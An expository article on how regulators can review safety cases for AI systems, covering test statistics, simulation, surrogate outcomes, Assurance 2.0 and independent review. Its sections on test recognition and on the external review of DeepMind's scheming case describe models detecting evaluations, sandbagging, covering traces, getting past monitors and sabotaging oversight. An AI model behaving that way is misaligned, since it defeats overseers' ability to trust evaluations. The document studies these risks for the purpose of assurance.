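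The runway detector's test set contained 3,488 images, but they came from only nine flights. If the images were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 2.1 percentage points. If every image from a flight told the reviewer the same thing, there would be nine samples and a margin of 41 points. The truth lies in between, and a standard correction gives an idea of where:

effective samples = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

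where *m* is the number of images per flight and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two images from the same flight. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,488 images to the equivalent of about 88, with a margin of roughly 13 points.

The applicant should report results flight by flight, because if most of the errors fall in one or two flights, the effective sample is small and some condition on those flights probably caused the errors. Neither type of bound helps if service differs from the test, because both assume that test and service data come from the same source.

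### Whether simulation predicts reality

Durand and colleagues gave their runway detector an illustrative target of no more than one failure in 10,000 approaches. Demonstrating that directly would take about 30,000 real approaches without a failure, so they used simulation. Their algorithm chooses simulated approaches near the boundary between success and failure, where each new test is most informative. In a demonstration they deliberately stopped early, the algorithm estimated 58 failures in 10,000 approaches.

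One suggested remedy is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the target. Restricting a system to the conditions in which it works is good practice. But a company that picks the limit after seeing the results needs new data to confirm it, just as it would need to retest the best of 20 versions, because the good results may be partly luck.

All of this depends on the simulator, which Durand and colleagues say the applicant should validate by flight test. The check is much stronger if the applicant writes down the simulator's predictions before the flights. Suppose the simulator predicts 15 missed aircraft in 300 real encounters and the crews record 30. If the simulator were right, fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 300 encounters would produce that many misses, so the reviewer can reject the simulator. The totals can also match by accident.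 If the simulator predicts misses in haze and the real ones happen over snow, it has failed even if the totals match.

The helicopter company needs a good model of the camera, and it also has to show that pilots react in flight as they do in the simulator. It could fly test aircraft past at a safe distance, without telling the pilots when, and compare their reaction times with those in the simulator. If pilots reacted more slowly in real flight, the benefit would be smaller than claimed, even if the camera performed exactly as simulated.

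### An outside test of the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built a model that scores patients for sepsis risk, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

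Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's chosen alert level, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

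Leakage seems to be part of the explanation. One of the model's inputs was doctors' orders for antibiotics, so it could score well by picking up that a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested this at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they left out predictions made after clinicians had begun to respond, the model did about as well as chance. An applicant with a similar system should therefore show how it performs while a warning could still change what someone does.

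The Michigan results do not cover every use of the model. In 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it, adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and making it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and had begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. If each hospital trains its own version, that version also needs to be checked there.

Even the original model may have been useful in the right setting. In a randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients in Cleveland (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022), staff who saw the alerts gave antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for staff who did not see them. A regulator that looked only at the AUC from Michigan might have rejected a model that sped up treatment in Cleveland.

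### Surrogate outcomes

Time to antibiotics is a surrogate outcome, an event or measurement that stands in for the harm. Applicants use surrogates because the harm is too rare to count. The helicopter company might count close passes between aircraft, and a car maker might count hard braking.

A surrogate that correlates with harm under current practice is a reliable guide to a new system's safety only if the system leaves the relation between them intact. Suppose human drivers brake hard 1,000 times per million miles, and one in 1,000 of those events ends in a crash. A new system brakes hard only 500 times over the same distance, but some of those events happen because it reacts late, so one in 400 ends in a crash. The crash rate rises by 25 per cent, from 1 to 1.25 per million miles, even though hard braking has halved.

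In a well-known case from medicine, doctors gave drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack because these heartbeats predict death. Echt and colleagues (1991) reported a randomised trial of two such drugs in 1,498 patients, all of whom had already had fewer irregular beats when treated. In the trial, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo.

A reviewer can ask why the surrogate should predict harm for this particular system, and whether the applicant has tuned the system to reduce the surrogate itself. If the applicant has tuned a car to brake hard less often, for example, hard braking becomes a poor measure of harm. Where some harm has occurred, the reviewer can also check whether the benefit holds for more severe outcomes. A benefit that shrinks as the events get worse may well disappear for deaths, which are too rare to check. Waymo reports a larger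 reduction for serious injuries than for injuries in general, which is encouraging.

### The version tested and the version deployed

The model that flies usually differs slightly from the one developers trained. To fit the model onto an aircraft's computer, engineers may remove parts of the network or store its numbers with fewer digits, and the new hardware may do the arithmetic differently. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this conversion. EASA's guidance accordingly has the applicant rerun the test set on the converted model and explain any difference. The guidance does not yet accept models that keep learning in service, because they would soon differ from the version that was tested.

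Software updates raise the same problem on a larger scale. An unchanged error rate is poor evidence that an update is harmless. If two versions each miss 1,000 aircraft in 100,000 recorded encounters, and 600 of those misses are the same, the new version misses 400 aircraft that the old one caught. If those 400 are mostly white gliders, the update has created a hazard for glider pilots without changing the overall error rate.

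The applicant can run the tested version and the version going into service on the same recordings and report any new failures. It can also supply a cryptographic hash of the tested model, a short code that changes if the file does. The reviewer can then compare this with the hash of the installed copy. If the two differ and nobody has repeated the tests, the results are for a different system. Experience with earlier versions should count in part when the changes are small and the applicant can show what they affect.

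Performance can also drift while the software stays the same, for example when new aircraft types appear or a camera lens ages. In September, EASA (2026) suggested questions to regulators from Asia and the Pacific, including how the applicant will detect such drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. An applicant with no answer is asking the regulator to assume that conditions will not change.

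### Systems that can recognise a test

In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test. The software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the difference, which researchers found by measuring emissions while driving.

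Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately. A large language model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because some of the text it learned from is about testing AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports on a model that considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as it should when it has an opportunity to misbehave. The helicopter company's camera cannot recognise tests, but Ryan says that sessions at EASA's AI conference in September covered language models, so aviation regulators may have to deal with the problem too.

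If a model goes through 1,000 test scenarios without misbehaving, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in tests is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 per cent. But if it considered in 960 of them that it might be in a test, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it has no such suspicion, and the bound for those situations is 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 per cent. Even this bound may be too low, because evaluators can count only the suspicions that show up in what the model writes, and the 40 scenarios may have been unusual in other ways.

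A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. It might be just as suspicious during ordinary work, in which case its behaviour in tests would be a fair guide to its behaviour in service. The rate of suspicion in tests therefore has to be compared with the rate in real tasks. A model that raises the possibility in 96 per cent of tests and 2 per cent of real tasks can tell them apart quite well. If the rates are 96 and 90 per cent, it mostly can't, though a clear sign that a task was real might still change what it does.

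The developer holds the records needed for this comparison, so a reviewer can ask for both figures. Evaluators can also rebuild tests from real tasks, which leaves fewer clues that the model is being tested. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can try to suppress its representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. If misbehaviour becomes more common as the model becomes less likely to detect a test, the original test results do not carry over to service, and the applicant has to drop them or argue from something else. If behaviour does not change, that is some reassurance, but the suppression may not have worked.

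An applicant can rely less on the model's good behaviour by limiting what the model can do. If a cockpit assistant has no connection to the flight controls, it cannot move them, however it interprets its situation, and engineers can confirm this by inspecting the aircraft. The assistant could still give the pilot bad advice, and its behaviour remains the main evidence about that risk. An applicant may also argue that a model is not capable of causing serious harm, as Google DeepMind did in a safety case whose outside review the next section covers. But tests of ability have a similar weakness if a model can recognise them and hold back.

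## Finding the gaps in the argument

Suppose the helicopter company has flown its camera past thousands of real aircraft, in the weather and light its customers fly in, and the camera detected 99 per cent of them. This is good evidence about the camera, but it doesn't show that collisions will halve. A detection prevents a collision only if it comes early enough for the pilot to look, understand and turn. A camera that reliably spots other aircraft only three seconds before impact could score 99 per cent and prevent hardly any collisions. The test data are correct, so checking them more carefully would not reveal this problem. The reviewer has to examine the reasoning that connects the data to the claim.

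### Three kinds of defeater

Some defeaters are evidence that the claim itself is false. If another operator has used the same warning system for years and its helicopters collide as often as before, the company's claim is probably false, however good its simulations were.

Other objections discredit the evidence. Suppose instructors flew the simulated encounters with the warning and trainees flew the ones without it. Collisions might still halve in service, but the simulator result would no longer be a reason to think so.

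A defeater can also break the step from the evidence to the claim even when every figure is right, as the three-second detections do.

The Boeing 787 battery case had all three problems: the two ventings contradicted the claimed rate, the ungrounded nail test was poor evidence, and the record of industrial cells did not apply to flight. Reviewers could have found the last two before the aircraft entered service, but the ventings happened afterwards. Direct counter-evidence is usually scarce for a new system, so a regulator without precedent has to rely mostly on testing the evidence and the reasoning.

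Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call a defeater "rebutting" if it contradicts the claim and "undercutting" if it challenges either the evidence or the step from the evidence to the claim. It helps to keep the two undercutting kinds apart because they need different remedies. If the evidence is bad, the company can repeat the test properly, but repeating it won't fix a broken step, which needs a different test or a narrower claim.

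### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases. The applicant lays out the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims that support it below and the evidence at the bottom. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true.

Few safety arguments start out without gaps. A helicopter company might list five hazards, show that it has dealt with each, and conclude that the system adds no unacceptable danger. That follows only if there is no sixth hazard. Assurance 2.0 requires the company to state this condition as a separate claim ("these are all the hazards") and support it with its own evidence. If the company has none yet, it marks the gap in the argument tree. Somebody still has to judge whether the list is complete, but the reviewer can see that the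 argument depends on it.

Precise wording matters in a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a company reporting that its system "Passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass that many tests if nobody counts the failures. The evidence supports a claim of reliability only if the tests were consecutive and the system failed no others.

The reviewer then asks how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the company claims that its camera misses no more than one aircraft in 1,000, and the reviewer fears that it misses one in 20. The camera detects all the aircraft in ten test encounters. This result had a 99 per cent chance if the miss rate is one in 1,000, but still had a 60 per cent chance if it is one in 20. The result fits the claim but is only weak evidence for it. After 200 encounters without a miss, the two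 chances are 82 per cent and less than one in 28,000, which is strong evidence for the claimed rate over the feared one.

One measure of this difference, for evidence *E* and claim *C*, is

[P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] ÷ [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)].

The confirmation measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Ten encounters give a value of about 0.25, and 200 give almost 1. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating it, because the probabilities are rarely known, and suggest rough judgements such as low, medium and high. Most of the benefit comes from asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

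Throughout the review, people search for defeaters and record them in the case. The applicant must show that each one is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or accept it openly as a remaining risk. To find more defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team build a counter-case, a structured argument that the main claim is false. A counter-case can succeed with one strong defeater because the applicant's argument needs every step to hold. Assigning people to argue the other side also directly counters confirmation bias. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged in 2020 that the usefulness of counter-cases was still untested.

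### Putting a number on confidence

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case by its logic, its answers to challenges, the risks that remain and, most controversially, the probability that it is right.

The simplest calculation multiplies the confidence in each premise, as with the helicopter company's six. Ten independent premises at 95 per cent each give

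0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

or 60 per cent confidence in the whole argument. Without independence, adding up the doubts guarantees only 50 per cent.

The product is a useful warning against long arguments, but it also penalises applicants who state all their premises. An applicant who states only three of the ten gets 86 per cent for the same argument. A regulator that set a pass mark would therefore encourage applicants to state fewer premises.

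Researchers have proposed many more elaborate methods. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Their proposers had mostly supported them with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed the inputs to those examples to look for implausible answers, and found them for nine of the twelve methods. The other three were not shown to be sound, because two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and the third had an unsuitable one.

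One kind of counter-example combines many good premises with a terrible one. Suppose a method averages its inputs, and an argument has 19 premises at 95 per cent and one at 5 per cent. The average is 90.5 per cent, even though the argument probably fails.

Another kind depends on how the applicant divides the argument. Two premises at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If the applicant splits the stronger one into ten premises, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent without any new evidence.

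The strangest result came from a method based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. In its example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete was 85 per cent, and confidence that the system was safe came out at 89.5 per cent. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, meaning that the engineers had almost certainly overlooked a hazard, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent.

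Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of these results come from applying arithmetic to arguments that are already unsound. In their method, reviewers check the logic and resolve the defeaters before anyone calculates anything. Reviewers would reject a premise at 5 per cent as untrue at that stage. Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived, because ten small test campaigns each justify less confidence than one large campaign. For the list of hazards, they multiply confidence in the list by confidence in the other premises together. If the other premises are at 90 per cent, a list at 85 per cent gives 76.5 per cent confidence in safety, and a list at 0.01 per cent gives 0.009 per cent.

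*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) and other works by the same researchers multiplied confidences or added doubts. The researchers now recommend neither calculation for general use. Both give very low figures for any long argument and largely ignore how its parts fit together. Sometimes two premises support the same claim in different ways, as a flight trial and a mathematical proof might, and having both should raise confidence. The new method uses different formulas for different relations between premises.

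This answers the particular counter-examples fairly well. But reviewers must agree on which premises are true before the calculation starts, and in hard cases they disagree about this. A premise in which one reviewer has 60 per cent confidence might pass that reviewer's logical check and fail a colleague's. A method can also avoid absurd answers without giving accurate ones. Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and Bloomfield and Rushby offer a better-reasoned method but do not test it in either way.

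Numbers may still help reviewers compare arguments. Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, cite interviews with 19 practitioners and conclude that it is significantly doubtful whether a reliable absolute figure can be obtained. They used Assurance 2.0 anyway, because its comparative judgements could inform a decision to deploy a system. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) makes this type of comparison by varying confidence in one assumption and tracing the effect on the main claim. Even if nobody believes the final percentage, a reviewer can use such a calculation to find premises where a small change has a large effect on the conclusion, and examine those more closely.

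### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that the company's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. They used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

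In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the team worked from public documents. The research organisation METR had closer contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For some of the six, this was their first safety case. Because Bloomfield took part, the review is also not an independent test of the method.

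The reviewers read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them. These early lists already included many of the problems they later developed in detail, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more of them. This is somewhat encouraging for a regulator short of staff, since a few independent readings take little time.

The reviewers then tried to establish what the claim covered. As worded, the claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, which covers much more than harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

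The team modelled the whole system to see what DeepMind's tests had left out. The system has eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and the tests mainly covered one, the language model. The other components can supply what the language model lacks. For example, a prompt may tell it where it is running, and stored notes may let it learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

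The team also worked out its own scenarios for how harm could occur, and some required neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, and a colleague approves a plausible change that later brings down a cloud service used by hospitals and airlines.

Two members checked the logic. Each took one branch of the argument, and then they criticised each other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already identified. For instance, DeepMind had acknowledged that an AI system might act too fast for human oversight, and that the model might have underperformed on the tests. It expected its conclusion to hold in the near future despite these doubts, but did not estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable.

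One of DeepMind's premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 as a counterexample. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, but the damage from the CrowdStrike update exceeds it and contradicts the premise as DeepMind worded it. However, both were accidents, and someone who wanted to cause the same damage would have to make the change look innocent. That takes some stealth, though probably less than the most skilled humans have.

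### Moderate support for the narrow claims

The reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.

| Claim | Support: stealth | Support: situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on the test tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tasks reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model lacks that ability | Weak | Weak |

DeepMind needed the claims in the bottom row, and the evidence was weakest for those. The model did fail the tasks, but not necessarily because it lacked the relevant awareness. It might have had that awareness but lacked the persistence or skill with tools to finish. It might also have had too little information in the test and could get more once deployed.

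The situational awareness tests were also less varied than they looked. Nine of the eleven checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative, one on covering up traces and one on getting past a monitor. Two others counted weakly against DeepMind's claim. In one of those, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

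The team considered publishing likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For independent results, the ratios multiply. Suppose each situational awareness test had a ratio of 2. Eleven independent tests would give a combined ratio of 2^11, or 2,048, which looks overwhelming, but three would give only 8. The combined ratio therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the tests are independent.

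Barrett and colleagues declined to publish such figures because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More exact arithmetic would also not have settled the main disagreements, which were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results would carry over to real use. The two team members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise made them examine it from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful. The team did not calculate overall confidence either, because Assurance 2.0 allows that only once the argument is sound. A regulator using the method should therefore expect no overall confidence figure while the argument is still unsound, which is when it most wants one.

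### Three counter-cases

The reviewers built three counter-cases to show that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The reviewers' first counter-case challenged the use of test results to show that a model lacks an ability. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The tests were narrow, and they recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but doesn't use it. The reviewers added that behavioural tests alone cannot provide the assurance a highly critical system needs.

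The second was about human oversight. DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could shut the model down. AI systems can also produce more than people can check, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. If the model helps write the software that monitors it, it could sabotage that oversight.

In the third, the reviewers argued that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Results for one version may not apply to the next, the testing software may be faulty, and commercial pressure may weaken controls after the safety case is finished.

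Some of these objections are more useful to a regulator than others. Objections such as the limits of behavioural testing and the difficulty of ruling out sandbagging apply to every current language model. They are good reasons for caution, but by Assurance 2.0's standard they do little to help compare two applicants, because a careful developer would face them as much as a careless one. The finding that nine of eleven tests were nearly the same is specific to this case, and DeepMind could fix the problem by writing better tests.

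The reviewers also found the argument clear and the tests thoughtful, and they commended DeepMind for releasing the tests publicly. They called the case more explicit about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications of this kind. That openness made the review possible, but a regulator that only counted defeaters would treat DeepMind worse than a company that had listed none.

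It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to deploy the model. The document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but DeepMind's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, but if DeepMind meant the case as research, some of the gaps they found, such as the lack of a hazard log, are much less serious. They also faulted the case for departing from the notation used with Assurance 2.0, although Rushby notes that DeepMind had not followed any specific method. A regulator can avoid this uncertainty by having the applicant state at the start which decision the case supports.

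### How well reviewers find flaws

The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find serious problems, but it doesn't show how many they missed. Measuring that requires testing reviewers on arguments whose flaws are already known.

In one of the human studies that Graydon and Holloway describe, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale, and later to judge some of them again. The students' second answers typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 1.0 points, depending on the type of argument, so the same student might call an argument strong the first time and middling the second. The students' answers differed from the results of the researchers' formula by about as much, but the researchers had used the same answers to set up the formula. They also had no independent way of knowing which judgements were right.

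In the other study, Nair and colleagues presented a method for assessing evidence to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight were neutral. The experts were giving opinions after a presentation by the method's own designers, so their answers are weak evidence that the method works.

Language models could make review much cheaper. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four published assurance cases, for a painkiller pump, a messaging server, a lane-keeping system and part of a self-driving system. Each model applied four review criteria to each case under three styles of instruction and did every review five times, producing 960 reviews. Two of the researchers agreed on scoring guidelines, and one of them then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative,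 coherent and useful it was.

The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.95 (lower is better) when it had step-by-step instructions and a worked example, and 2.92 with only a description of the task. All four models did worse at criticising the argument and finding defeaters, the part of the job that matters most to a regulator. Their average usefulness scores for this task ranged from 2.7 to 3.55 with detailed instructions, while DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.55 and 1.9 for checking that the case was properly laid out.

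In the pump's safety case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly found no support for the claim that the designers had dealt with the danger of overdose. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the same gap, but wrongly listed a second, well-supported claim with the same label as unsupported. All four models sometimes invented content or overlooked unfinished parts of an argument. They also listed documents as missing that the researchers had not given them. The models' average ratings of the cases looked similar, but their individual ratings agreed about as often as chance would predict.

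These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the scores are probably out of date. A more lasting limitation is that Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could judge whether a review read well but not what share of the flaws it caught. Applicants can also use the same models. If the helicopter company revises its case until a model finds no more flaws, the regulator will learn very little from that model's clean review.

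A review body could test how well its reviewers, human or machine, find flaws by planting some. It could take a well-tested safety case from another field, remove some evidence or insert a false step, and count how many of the changes the reviewers notice. If they catch six out of ten, the body knows not to treat a report that finds no flaws as proof that the argument is sound.

Two reviewers working separately on a live case can roughly estimate how many defeaters they have both missed. Suppose one finds 12 defeaters and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's defeaters, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of the total. The total would then be about 20, and since the two have found 16 between them, about four are still missing. This estimate assumes that all defeaters are equally easy to find and that what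 one reviewer misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Two engineers with the same training may well overlook the same gap, so the number still missing is probably higher than four.

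## What makes a check independent

A regulator that wants an independent check has to ask what the reviewer is independent of, because an outside organisation will not necessarily catch what the first reviewer missed. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems, yet it endorsed the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports.

### Money, organisation, method and data

A reviewer is financially independent if the applicant cannot reward a favourable verdict or punish an unfavourable one. A consultancy that works for the helicopter company and hopes for more business from it does not meet this standard. A reviewer paid by the applicant can still be independent. American drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications, but they owe the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug.

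Organisational independence depends on who can give the reviewer orders, withhold staff or suppress the findings. The Boeing employees who checked compliance for the FAA lacked it because they worked for the company they were checking.

A check is independent in method if the reviewer reaches the answer by a different route. An outside engineer who reruns the helicopter company's simulator with the company's settings will get 50 per cent again and repeat any mistake in the simulator. Independence of data requires evidence that the applicant did not collect or select. This kind of independence is often the hardest to get for a new system, because only the applicant has used it.

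IIHS's comparison of Waymo with human drivers was independent of Waymo in its funding and method, but not fully in its data, because it relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10 per cent, the crash rates calculated by IIHS and Waymo would both have been 9 per cent too low.

Financial and organisational independence mostly affect whether a reviewer is willing to report a flaw, while independence of method and data affects whether the reviewer can find it. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with willingness, so a reviewer can satisfy all of them and still have no way to discover that a test log is incomplete.

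### What each check can catch

The table ranks five checks roughly by how much each can catch.

| Check | Flaw caught | Flaw missed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the document | Missing step, vague claim, figures that disagree | Sound-looking summary of bad data | The safety case |
| Audit the data collection | Lost, unlogged or invented records | Wrong analysis of good records | Original logs, test sites, staff |
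| Re-run the analysis on raw data | Miscounts, dropped cases, a convenient cut-off date | Events that nobody recorded | The full data set and its definitions |
| Test on cases the applicant has never seen | Leakage, overfitting, weak performance in untried conditions | Failures too rare for a short test | A working copy of the system |
| Build a rival analysis | Wrong comparator, wrong model, forgotten hazard | Errors in data or assumptions that both analyses share | Data, and months of expert time |

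The table's order is only rough, because a lower check does not replace the ones above it. For example, a rival analysis that uses the applicant's data will repeat any errors in that data, even if its method is original.

Some of these checks take less work than they seem to. Suppose the helicopter company submits records of 10,000 encounters and 5 per cent of them are wrong. A reviewer who picks 59 at random and compares each with the original video has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong record (1 − 0.95^59). But no sample of the submitted records can reveal encounters that the company left out. To find those, the reviewer has to check a list from another source, such as the airfield's record of the test flights, for flights without data.

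Or suppose the company claims that its camera misses 1 per cent of aircraft, and the reviewer arranges 100 encounters in places and weather that the company did not choose. If the claim is right, the chance of four or more misses is only about 2 per cent. If the camera really misses 5 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. A hundred encounters cannot confirm a miss rate of 1 per cent, but they will probably expose a large exaggeration. The reviewer has to choose conditions that the claim covers, or a camera that is as good as the company says may fail as well. (The Dutch regulator ran its own tests of Tesla's system, which a later section covers.)

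### Why two reviewers can miss the same flaw

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of the flaws in safety cases. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of all flaws lie in data that neither reviewer can see. Both reviewers miss all of these. Each still misses 20 per cent overall, so the other 10 percentage points must come from the visible 90 per cent, of which each reviewer misses one-ninth. The share that escapes both is

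0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.111,

or about 11 per cent. Each reviewer is as good as before, but nearly three times as many flaws get past the pair.

A third reviewer with the same access would reduce the share only to 10.1 per cent, and no number of extra reviewers could bring it below 10. Suppose the regulator instead replaces one of the original two with someone who can see the data and who misses 20 per cent of both hidden and visible flaws. The share that escapes both is then

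0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × (1/9) × 0.20 = 0.04,

which is 4 per cent again. On these numbers, giving one reviewer access to the data is worth far more than hiring a third reader.

### When a second argument adds little

An applicant can also offer two different arguments for the same claim, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this to the saying that "two heads are better than one". Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much confidence the second argument adds.

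One example uses two arguments to show that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. In the first, engineers run 4,602 tests without a failure. This argument depends on the oracle, which is whatever marks each test result right or wrong. In the second, they formally verify that the program matches its specification, which helps only if the specification is right. An expert supplies probabilities for these assumptions and for how they are linked, and a Bayesian network combines them with the results.

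Under one set of beliefs, either argument alone left about 12 per cent doubt in the claim, and the two together left 4.5 per cent. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4 per cent. Even 4.5 per cent is favourable, because the example's probabilities make it unlikely that the specification and the oracle are both wrong. If the two tended to be wrong together, and each assumption on its own stayed as probable as before, the same formulas would give a doubt of about 9 per cent. That seems more realistic, since people who misunderstood what the system should do may have written both.

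Additional evidence can even lower confidence. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, 10,006 tests without a failure raised the expert's confidence from 80 per cent to 99.96 per cent. A successful verification on its own raised it to 96.6 per cent. With both, confidence was 96.7 per cent, so adding the verification to the tests increased the expert's doubt almost ninetyfold.

This happened because the expert believed that the program almost certainly contained some small fault, and that checking it against a correct specification would expose the fault. The model also assumes, conservatively, that a program always passes when the specification is wrong. A pass was therefore evidence of a wrong specification, and it raised the probability of one from about 1 in 2,400, the figure after the tests, to about 1 in 27.

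Littlewood and Wright found this example by a computer search. They accept that some of its inputs look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts would hold such beliefs. But the same worry arises in ordinary cases. If the helicopter company reports no misses in 10,000 encounters, some of them in haze, a reviewer should wonder whether the scoring software can register a miss. A quick test would be to run it on a few recordings in which the camera plainly failed.

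### Sizewell B and the British nuclear regulator

Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two lines of argument when safety depends on software. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the developers followed good practice from start to finish. The second consists of independent confidence-building measures, in which people separate from the supplier examine and test the finished product.

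In an early example, outside specialists used mathematical tools to analyse the source code of the main protection channel at Sizewell B. Engineers also compared the program stored in the memory chips with the source code, in case translation had introduced a fault. Reading the source code could not have revealed such a fault, so the comparison added more than a second reading would have. But neither check would necessarily reveal a mistake in the system's requirements.

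The safety case originally required the main channel to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. After all this work, the regulators were still not confident enough in that figure, but the independent measures helped them settle on one in 1,000, which they could defend. Both the case and the decision relied heavily on expert judgement, because nobody had a formula for turning clean results from code analysis into a failure rate.

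### Re-analysis of drug trials at the FDA

The FDA expects drug companies to submit data on individual patients as well as summaries of their trials. Its statisticians can then repeat the company's analysis and change the cut-off date or the definition of an event to see whether the drug still shows a benefit.

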